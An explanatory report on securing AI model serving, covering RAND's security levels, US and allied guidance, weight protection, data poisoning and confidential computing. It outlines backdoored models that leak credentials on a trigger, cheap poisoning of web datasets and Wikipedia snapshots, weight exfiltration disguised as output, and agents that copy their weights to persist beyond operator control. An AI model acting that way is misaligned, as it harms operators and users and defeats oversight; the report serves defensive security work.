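# Security practices for serving AI models: government guidance and international cooperation

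## What serving an AI model involves, and who advises on protecting it

Serving an AI model means running a trained model so that people or other programs can send it requests and get answers. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from training, the long and expensive process that makes the model. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that serves a model therefore has to keep the weights secret while strangers use the model around the clock, and it also has to protect what they type in.

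National cybersecurity agencies have published advice on protecting AI model serving since 2023. Much of it comes from the United States and four close intelligence partners (the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand), and almost all of it is voluntary. The advice concerns particular machines and the points at which data on them is exposed. The easiest way to identify these is to follow a single request.

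### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chat application and asks for a summary. The application sends the text, called the prompt, in a message to the provider's API, the interface through which outside programs reach the model. It also sends an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer to bill. The customer usually keeps this key on the application's own server or, if the programmers were careless, in code that anyone can read. Encryption protects the message while it crosses the internet.

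A gateway at the edge of the provider's network decrypts the message, and from then on the contract is readable text inside the provider's systems. The gateway checks the customer's key and whether their recent requests exceed a limit, and it often runs the prompt through a filter for forbidden uses. It also logs the time, the account, the length of the request and, if the provider's policy calls for it, the prompt itself. The provider keeps these logs after the request ends, sometimes for weeks, and billing systems, engineers and abuse investigators all use them. The logs can easily hold more user data than the machines running the model do at any one moment.

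The request then goes to the scheduler, a program that decides which group of chips will handle it and when. The chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processors, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. They work efficiently only when they process many requests at once, so the scheduler batches the contract with requests from other customers. Software running alongside the scheduler splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with.

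The weights are already in place. When the server started up, it fetched them from storage as an encrypted file, obtained the decryption key from a separate key-management service and loaded the plain numbers into the accelerators' memory. There they stay for as long as the model is in service. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds less than a tenth of that. The provider has to spread such a model over at least eleven chips, then repeat the arrangement for every further copy that demand calls for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, likewise reckoned frontier models in terabytes in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its study of how to keep weights from thieves. (A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its time.)

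The chips run the whole prompt through the weights and store the intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache. These keys are unrelated to cryptographic keys. The chips then produce the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the weights and adds to the cache. The cache is a form of user data, because someone who obtained it could recover much of the prompt. Providers often keep it for a while so that the chips don't have to reprocess the earlier text when the user asks a follow-up question.

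The answer passes back through an output filter, the gateway and the encrypted connection to the lawyer's screen, and a second log entry records it. By then the contract has been readable in the gateway, in the scheduler's queue, on the accelerators and perhaps in the logs. The weights have stayed on the machines that hold them. Answering an ordinary request doesn't require moving them, and much of the advice on protecting weights relies on this.

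### What an attacker may want

Most official concern is about copying the weights, and RAND's reason for it is partly economic. Building a frontier model from scratch takes data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, which their structure may reveal. These prices are from 2024, but the gap is so wide that their age hardly matters. The thief can also use the model without restriction or monitoring, because the gateway's filters and logs aren't copied with the weights.

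RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks happened without a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its model's files to approved researchers, Mistral had given its own to an early customer, and in each case someone outside the company then posted them.

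Other attackers may want the lawyer's contract rather than the model, and for them the gateway and the logs are better targets than the accelerators. An attacker might also prefer to alter the model, for example by replacing the stored weights with a version that writes flawed code on a certain cue, or by editing the standing instructions that a provider adds to every prompt. Misuse takes less effort, because an outsider with a stolen API key, or a prompt that gets the model past its safeguards, can use the model for forbidden tasks without taking any files. Someone who only wants to stop the service can flood it with requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

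A protection against one of these aims may do nothing against another. Locking down the weights leaves the logs as they were.

### Why a served model is harder to protect than a stored one

A developer who only wanted to store a model could encrypt the weights, lock the disk in a vault and keep the key somewhere else. Serving the model undoes each of these protections. Ordinary accelerators compute on unencrypted numbers, so the weights and the key that decrypts them have to be on the same running machine. That machine has to be reachable from the internet, if only through the gateway, and RAND noted that the demand for constant availability through an API limits how far a commercial provider can isolate a model. Each extra copy of the model is another place to steal it from, and engineers need access to the servers to patch and repair them. The most awkward problem is that the servers have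 to send answers to users, so the provider cannot simply block outgoing traffic, and an intruder can try to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary output.

A provider has two advantages in protecting a model's weights. The first is that customers need only the model's answers, and even most of the developer's own staff do not need to read the full weights, so the provider can put the weights behind a narrow interface. The second is the size of the weights. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but about six months at one megabit per second, and the slower line can still carry some thirty thousand tokens of text every second. A provider that can enforce such a limit in hardware has much more time to notice a theft.

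RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable state attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It based this largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The conclusion is informed opinion that nobody has tested by experiment, though the companies had little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

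### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, defined by how many skilled people work on one operation, for how long, and with how much money. It then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which would probably stop an attacker in the matching category. Each level has a long list of measures, and the table shows one from each list.

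| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Install software updates promptly |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers and off staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Let staff use the weights only through an interface that resists copying |
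| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | Work on the weights only in a completely isolated network |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is the hard one for a company. Up to SL3, it faces people who want money or hold a grudge, and it can defend against them with tools that large firms already know. Above SL3, it faces patient organisations with legal protection in their home countries and access to communications networks. In 2024 RAND urged frontier developers to start immediately on measures that included reducing the number of people with access to weights, moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and hardening the interfaces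 to the model. It judged most of these measures feasible within about a year if companies prioritised them, and found that companies had not yet fully implemented them.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It does not cover users' data, tampering, misuse through the legitimate API or loss of service, so a provider could reach a high level such as SL4 and still leave the lawyer's contract in a badly guarded log. RAND also declined to say which models should meet which level.

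Another difficulty has grown since 2024, because the categories are based on head count and budget, and AI changes what a few people with little money can do. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, has warned that attackers already use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). If software can do the work of ten experienced people, a lone professional with $10,000 belongs in a higher category than the one RAND assigned. The levels remain a useful vocabulary, but the head counts and budgets attached to them need more caution.

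### From weights to know-how

RAND has since extended the scheme to another kind of asset, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Stealing these could save a thief years of work. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

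Ideas are much harder to secure than a two-terabyte file, because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can be passed on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an outsider might obtain them. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence work and weaknesses in staff and procedure as highly feasible routes for every category of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole and how many machines hold it.

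The result is a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attackers. ISL1 and ISL2 amount to ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes and network segmentation. ISL4 and ISL5 add shielded and isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. The authors doubt that companies could manage all of this without government help. A company may choose different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

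An attacker who breaks into the serving machines may steal the model's weights, and access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### The agencies and their new names

RAND can only make recommendations. The bodies that turn recommendations like these into official advice have quite different purposes, and two of the American ones have recently changed their names.

The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive systems and gathers foreign intelligence. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, as the Associated Press reported in *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An account published by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, described the centre as the future focal point for best practices and risk frameworks, working with industry, universities and "select foreign partners".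 The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards.

NIST's AI centre now has its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (NIST, 2025). The third name followed from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes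 the order's full text.

The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page now uses that name (SISC for short) for the former AI Security Center, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses the new name for the former CAISI. Both centres issued a joint publication under their new names on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

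MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as the same technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, and that agencies need not revise older documents. SI can therefore include a spam filter, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for machines far beyond human ability. Readers will see both sets of terms for years, sometimes on one page. For example, NIST still lists an assessment by "CAISI" under the CAISSI heading.

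The NSA describes AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers data theft, tampering and misuse as well as stolen weights. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST has also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure US dominance of international standards, so foreign governments that receive its advice have reason to keep these goals in mind.

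The usual foreign partners are the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. All four belong to their countries' signals intelligence agencies, the counterparts of the NSA. These agencies have shared intelligence for decades.

### Advice and law

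Nearly everything these bodies publish on AI is guidance, which providers can ignore without breaking the law. The NSA has a legal mandate to issue such guidance, but providers don't have to follow it. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but not to private AI companies. The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models, and the buildings and machines that house them, adequate cybersecurity protection.

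An American executive order is binding on government agencies but usually voluntary for companies. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days for work on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". It only encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

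A single document can also cover both advice and law. In practices published in October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA remind organisations of their legal duties to report cyber incidents to CISA, and ask them to share further information with the two centres voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If a government buyer writes guidance into a contract, or a legislature refers to it in a statute, it effectively becomes binding on whoever signed the contract or falls under the law.

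Joint guidance is a document issued under the names of agencies from several countries. The main publications since 2023, with one purely American document at the end, are these:

- **November 2023:** *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, led by the British centre and CISA, with agencies from 18 countries.
- **January 2024:** *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, led by Australia.
- **April 2024:** *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, led by the NSA's AI Security Center, with CISA, the FBI and the four partner countries. Of all these documents it bears most directly on serving.
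- **May 2025:** *AI Data Security*, from the NSA, CISA and the FBI with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- **December 2025:** *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, led by CISA and Australia, with Germany and the Netherlands among the partners.
- **October 2026:** *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, from NIST, the NSA and CISA, without a foreign co-signatory.

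## Securing the servers and networks that hold the model

The agencies' main advice on running a model is NSA's eleven-page *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). It is for organisations that run a model somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud, and is most useful to those with valuable data and capable enemies. It does not cover customers of a hosted service, such as a lawyer who pastes a contract into one. CISA's announcement of the guidance, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, gives the same scope.

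Most of the advice is ordinary computer security. The agencies reason that models are software, so they have the same weaknesses as other software, plus a few specific to models.

### Responsibility, boundaries and containers

An AI project often starts with a data science team that gets a server and experiments on it, and the security department may hear of the project only when something breaks. The agencies therefore want the person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system too. That person records the threats, the damage they could do and the risks the organisation has decided to accept.

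The main tool for this is a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how they might do it, and the assumptions behind the defences. The agencies advise operators to require one from the model's developer. A buyer can put that requirement in a contract, but someone who downloads a free model has no contract and usually has to write the threat model themselves.

The agencies recommend placing firewalls with allow lists between the AI system and the rest of the network. These refuse every connection that the operator has not approved in advance. An internal system can restrict connections much more than a public service can. If employees use the model only from one office network, its server needs no route to the internet, and without one, an intruder who reaches the server will struggle to send anything out. The agencies also recommend zero trust, a design in which systems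 check the identity behind every request, even one from inside the network, because an intruder may already be there.

The model should run inside its boundary in a hardened container or a virtual machine. A container limits which files and programs the software can access, but it shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that core can let an intruder out of the container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape. Accelerators weaken both arrangements somewhat, because the model reaches the chips through drivers and firmware that also have flaws. The agencies therefore tell operators to follow the chip makers' security notices and install their patches.

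### Encryption keys and model files

The operator encrypts the weights, outputs and logs on disk, and keeps the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. In a common arrangement, the weights have their own 32-byte key, which the operator stores in encrypted form, and only the HSM can decrypt it for the model server. Someone who steals a disk or a backup can't read the data, but an intruder who controls the running server can read all of it, because the HSM still responds to that server's requests.

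Encryption keeps a file secret, but the operator also needs to know that it is the file the publisher released. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing just one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash. A digital signature links the hash to a private key that only the publisher holds. The operator computes the hash of the downloaded file, compares it with the published one and checks the signature, because anyone who can replace a file on a web page can probably replace the hash printed next to it. The agencies want operators to keep a hash of every release in a vault, away from the files themselves, so that an intruder who alters the model cannot also alter the hash.

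A hash or signature reveals only changes made after publication, as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* points out. (This is the New Zealand edition of a guide to AI supply chains that Australia's cyber centre issued with seven partner agencies in March 2026.) If the publisher's own copy was bad, its signature will still be valid. Many models have no signature at all. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a file came from before they test how it behaves, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

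The agencies also tell operators to inspect a new model in a separate zone before running it in the main network. One reason is that loading some model files can run malicious code. Pickle, long a common format, stores instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious Pickle file can therefore run whatever code its maker put there. Formats such as safetensors hold only a model's weights and a description of their layout. NCSC-NZ recommends weight-only formats wherever possible, since they rarely have significant drawbacks. It is less confident about scanners, and cites 2025 research in which malicious model files reached popular sharing platforms without triggering their security checks.

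A safe format does not protect against bad behaviour the model has learned. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train the model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. When they ran the model through a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Both experiments, reported by Help Net Security, show that the attack is cheap, but not how often attackers use it. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can test such a model for weeks without finding anything wrong.

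NCSC-NZ suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can break up malware hidden in the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression and fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that the developer trained in, without making the model any worse at its ordinary tasks. An operator who alters a model in this way has to retest its safeguards.

### The model in service

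When the model goes into service, the operator has to control who can use it. The agencies recommend authentication, which establishes who is calling the API, and authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. A purchasing clerk, for example, might have permission to ask questions but not to upload a new model. The operator should also check incoming data for malformed or malicious content. These checks are good at catching corrupt files but much worse at catching prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer the model by putting instructions in text it reads. Prompt injection is harder to catch because the attacker can word a harmful instruction like a harmless one.

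Logging is supposed to catch what the other controls miss. The agencies want records of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts for signs such as very frequent or repetitive requests, which may come from a program probing the model. Recording every number the chips compute for a large language model would be impractical, so the operator has to choose which intermediate states are worth keeping, such as the documents the system looked up.

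Administrators need tighter controls than users because they can change the system. They should log in with multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and administer the system from computers they use for nothing else. If an administrator reads email on the same machine, a malicious attachment could give an intruder the same powers. The agencies prefer permissions based on attributes to those based on roles. A role might let every engineer query the model, while attributes can restrict this to engineers on a certain project, at a company computer, during working hours. The agencies also advise hiring outsiders to audit the system and try to break into it before it goes into service.

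If an update goes wrong or an intruder alters the model, the operator should be able to return quickly to the last known good version. This only works if the earlier version was sound, so rolling back won't remove a backdoor that was in the original download.

The agencies recommend keeping backups that nobody can change, especially of logs, so that an intruder can't erase evidence of the intrusion. They also recommend irretrievably deleting models and keys after any process that exposes them. These two aims conflict slightly for logs that contain users' prompts, which need both protection from changes and eventual deletion. One solution is to encrypt the log entries and destroy the encryption key when the retention period ends, which leaves the backup intact but unreadable.

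### What the measures for weights stop

The specific advice on protecting weights consists of only three bullet points and an example in an earlier paragraph, but each measure addresses a real attack.

Two-person control requires two authorised people to act together before anyone can reach the weights. It stops a lone employee who wants to sell the model, and an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password. It fails when two people collude, and it weakens when the second person approves requests without reading them, which is likely if there are dozens a day. It is also hard to apply to the serving software, which has to load the weights after every restart, at any hour, and an intruder who takes over that software can read them too.

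The highly restricted zone is a separate enclave in the network with few, closely guarded connections to anything else. It defends well against the most common kind of break-in, in which someone opens a malicious attachment and the intruder moves from that person's computer to more valuable ones. It can't stop an attack through a connection that the zone has to allow. The agencies describe the zone as a place to store weights, but a model in service also has a copy in the accelerators' memory, which needs different protection. They mention a hardware security module (HSM) as an alternative store, but these devices only have room for keys and couldn't hold a two-terabyte file.

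Interfaces should return only the data that a task requires. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an API can return many of these probabilities or only the chosen text. Returning the probabilities gives an attacker far more information per request. The agencies justify this measure as a way to inhibit "model inversion", which their later sheet on data defines as recovering details of the training data. The measure therefore protects training data as well as weights, by making both slower and more expensive to reconstruct. It can't prevent distillation from ordinary answers. The NSA, the FBI and CISA accuse six Chinese companies of such distillation on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

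The last measure is to disable unneeded communication hardware, such as wireless adapters and spare ports. This removes ways to carry data out that bypass the firewall, but the network cable that serves users has to stay, and an intruder can use it too. Switching off a radio also doesn't affect the faint electromagnetic signals that working chips give off, or the differences in timing and power use from which an attacker can infer secrets. The agencies mention these separately and recommend protecting against them "as feasible", but don't specify what protection to use.

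If a company runs an open-weight model exactly as published, a thief gains nothing by copying it because he could have downloaded the same weights. These measures against copying make sense for a closed model that a customer has licensed and installed on its own machines. They also make sense for an open-weight model that a company has fine-tuned on confidential material, because an attacker might extract some of that material from the weights. For everyone else, altered weights and stolen data are the greater danger.

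### Provenance, poisoned data and drift

A second joint sheet, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), extends the earlier advice to the data used to train a model and the data the model handles in operation. Its intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The basic practice is to track provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that people can add entries to but not remove them from. Whoever changes a dataset signs the new version, and hashes reveal unsigned changes. If a model starts behaving strangely, its operator can trace which data changed and who changed it. The agencies also advise that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.

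They are concerned about poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material in training data, and they describe two cheap methods researchers explored in 2023. One uses the fact that some large image collections are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put new content at the old address, and the next person to download the collection receives it. Buying enough domains for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection, COYO-700M. The defence is simple: the curator publishes a hash of each item along with its address, and the downloader discards anything that doesn't match.

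The other method exploits timing. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month on a known schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a page is copied, and the copy will keep it even if volunteers later correct the live page. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Hashes don't catch this, because the page was already wrong when it was copied. The website can guard against it by copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough to review them.

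A company that installs a finished model can't apply either defence, because somebody else has already chosen the training data. The agencies suggest asking the developer to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. This assurance is limited, because it doesn't cover undiscovered poisoning and the makers of open-weight models often don't disclose their training data. The company has more control over the data it adds later, including reference documents, fine-tuning material and user feedback. The agencies want the company to give this data the same protection as training data.

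Even when its data is clean, a model can become less accurate as its inputs gradually change. This is called drift, and it happens, for example, when new kinds of malware appear that a detection system never saw in training. An operator who sees performance fall has to decide whether the cause is drift or an attack. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This is only a rough guide, because one cause of drift that the sheet lists, a data source switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker can poison data a little at a time. Operators can use the rule to decide what to investigate first, but they still need to investigate.

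### A defence contractor installs a model

Suppose a firm with 300 employees makes parts for radar systems and wants a model to search and summarise its maintenance manuals. The manuals contain controlled unclassified information, which the government considers sensitive but not secret. The firm chooses an open-weight model and will run it on two servers in its own building.

Before installation, the head of IT security takes charge and writes the threat model, since there is no vendor to ask. The weights are already public, so attackers probably want the manuals. An engineer downloads the model from the original publisher, in safetensors format, onto a computer with no connection to the company network. The hash matches, but she records the lack of a signature as an open risk. After a malware scan, she runs the model in a virtual machine with invented manuals and a few fake passwords to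 see whether it tries to pass them on. She also asks it 200 questions whose answers the firm knows and keeps the results for comparison. The firm records the approved version and its hash in a register, and nobody may run any other version.

On the first day, the servers accept connections only from the company's chat page and can't open any to the internet. Twenty engineers get access, using their normal accounts and a physical security key, and each can search only the manuals for their own projects. Summaries carry the same markings as the manuals they come from. The logs go to storage that nobody can overwrite, and an alert sounds if an account makes far more requests than usual. That afternoon the team practises cutting every connection and restoring the model from its archived copy, because a recovery plan that nobody has tried may not work.

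**After a suspected breach.** Three weeks later, an alert sounds at night because the account of an engineer on holiday has requested 400 summaries in an hour. The administrator on duty blocks the account and disconnects the servers, but leaves them switched on so that a specialist can copy their memory and disks. An automatic rollback could destroy this evidence. The team then checks the weights on disk against the hash in the register. They match, so nobody has altered the stored file, and a restart will replace the copy in memory in case someone changed that. The hash doesn't cover the manuals, so the team checks the logs to see which documents the account opened. They cancel every password and key that the intruder could have seen, and rebuild the servers from clean copies.

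The firm's contract also requires it to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) lists this requirement among those still in force. The 2024 sheet provides contact details for reporting to CISA and the FBI, but it sets no deadline and includes little about preserving evidence, so a contractor could follow all its technical steps and still breach its contract.

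### What the sheet leaves out for frontier developers

The sheet is mainly for operators who get a finished model from outside and need to check it and run it safely. Companies that serve their own frontier models have the most valuable weights, and they can use nearly all of the sheet's controls, but they have almost the opposite problem. They need to keep a model they made from getting out, when hundreds of their staff may have worked on it and copies run in several data centres, some of which may belong to other companies.

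The agencies refer readers to their 2023 guidelines for advice on design and development. The sheet does not mention limiting the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold weights, a measure RAND lists at SL4. The agencies also don't indicate which attackers each measure should stop. They advise operators to adapt the measures to their own threats, so an operator that underestimates its attackers will weaken them.

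U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act passed in December 2025, requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses peculiar to advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most. The section sets no publication date and allows the NSA to share the guidance in classified form with whichever agencies, researchers and companies its director chooses, so the most useful version may never be public.

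The same act also sets AI security requirements through Pentagon contracts. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and the framework expressly covers model weights. Its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which is closer to RAND's upper levels than anything in the 2024 sheet. The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. The section sets no deadline for implementing the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), though the department owed Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. A companion section requires a security policy for the AI that the department itself uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence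 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

A bill from two senators would go further by requiring the largest AI contractors to report how they prevent the theft of weights and to recertify this at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill went to committee in September 2026 and has no legal force.

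*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for frontier developers, but it covers agents that exceed their instructions, mostly during training and testing. It overlaps with weight protection only where the agencies flag copying weights as one way for an agent to persist outside its operator's control, as the National Law Review notes.

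### Whether the sheets are current, and who follows them

Both sheets are still at version 1.0, and neither appears to have a successor. The supply-chain guide of March 2026 lists the 2024 sheet as further reading, and a 2026 ExecutiveGov report on newer NSA advice mentioned the 2025 data sheet as part of the agency's existing work. The agencies do revise such documents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a summary of changes with the new edition of the supply-chain guide, which agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore also signed. An operator should read that guide together with the 2024 sheet, because the guide has much more on malicious model files.

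Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations follow the advice, and the evidence is indirect. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. This is plausible, but it is one commentator's opinion.

Defence contractors provide better evidence, because they have had binding cybersecurity requirements for years. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors met them. Its second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors to pass an independent assessment to win contracts involving controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July, saying its burdens were often prohibitive for small firms. According to Holland & Knight, the Small Business Administration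 put the cost at up to nearly $600,000 for a single business and the number of small businesses affected at more than 100,000. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that contractors' difficulty in meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason for the suspension. In September, officials were still reviewing industry's comments on reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

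If firms struggle to meet ordinary requirements in their contracts, few are likely to follow voluntary advice on two-person control and signed model files. The suspension also affects the framework for AI contractors, because Congress told the Pentagon to build it as an extension of existing programmes such as CMMC. For now, contractors must still assess themselves against the 110 controls in NIST's standard for protecting sensitive information and post their own scores.

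## Protecting weights and user data during computation

Encryption on disk doesn't protect a model in service, because the running server holds both the weights and the prompts in readable form. An intruder who controls the server can read them, and usually so can the cloud company that owns the machine. Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

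The practical alternative is confidential computing. The chips still work on decrypted data, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This part of the processor shields code and data in use from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. It can also prove to a remote computer which program is running. This proof is called attestation, and the owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until they receive it.

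### How the key reaches the model

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a cloud company's data centre without letting that company copy it. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because they are useless without the key. Getting the key to the right program, and to no other, takes six steps:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key at the factory and certifies the matching public key. This is the hardware root of trust, on which every later step depends.
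2. As the server starts up, the hardware measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of each component before running it. It combines each hash with the previous result, so a change to any component produces a different final value.
3. The protected program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the measurements and the public key.
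4. The developer's key server, which may be in another building or country, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It also compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it. An eavesdropper can't use it, because the private key exists only inside the protected environment.
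6. The program recovers the weights' key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

A user can require the same proof before sending a prompt. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system from a Stanford laboratory in which the user's computer requests reports from the server's AMD processor and its Nvidia H100 accelerator. The computer checks that both chips are genuine and in confidential mode, and that the software matches a hash the laboratory has published. It sends the prompt only if these checks pass, and the prompt stays encrypted until it is inside the confidential environment.

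If the lawyer from the earlier example used such a system, the contract would pass through the provider's gateway as unreadable text. The gateway could not filter the prompt for forbidden uses, so the provider would have to move its filter into the protected environment or remove it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the provider decrypts prompts on arrival and passes them to the environment. This can still keep the weights secret, but the lawyer has to trust the provider with the contract.

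Accelerators complicate this protection because they are separate from the main processor. Some, including the H100, have their own protected environment and can receive encrypted data. With others, the operator has to attach the accelerator to the processor's environment and block everything else on the machine from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method "is not airtight", since data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their study doesn't cover the connections between accelerators, which a provider also has to secure when it spreads a large model over many chips.

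### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation proves which program is running, but the program could still be malicious or badly written. It must be able to decrypt the weights, so a single bug could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone with something at stake to be able to inspect the program's source code, and they want proof that the running program was built from that code. The best method is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same code separately and get identical files. Without these checks, a user can't be sure that the developer hasn't added a function that copies prompts, and the developer has the same worry about a cloud company that builds the program.

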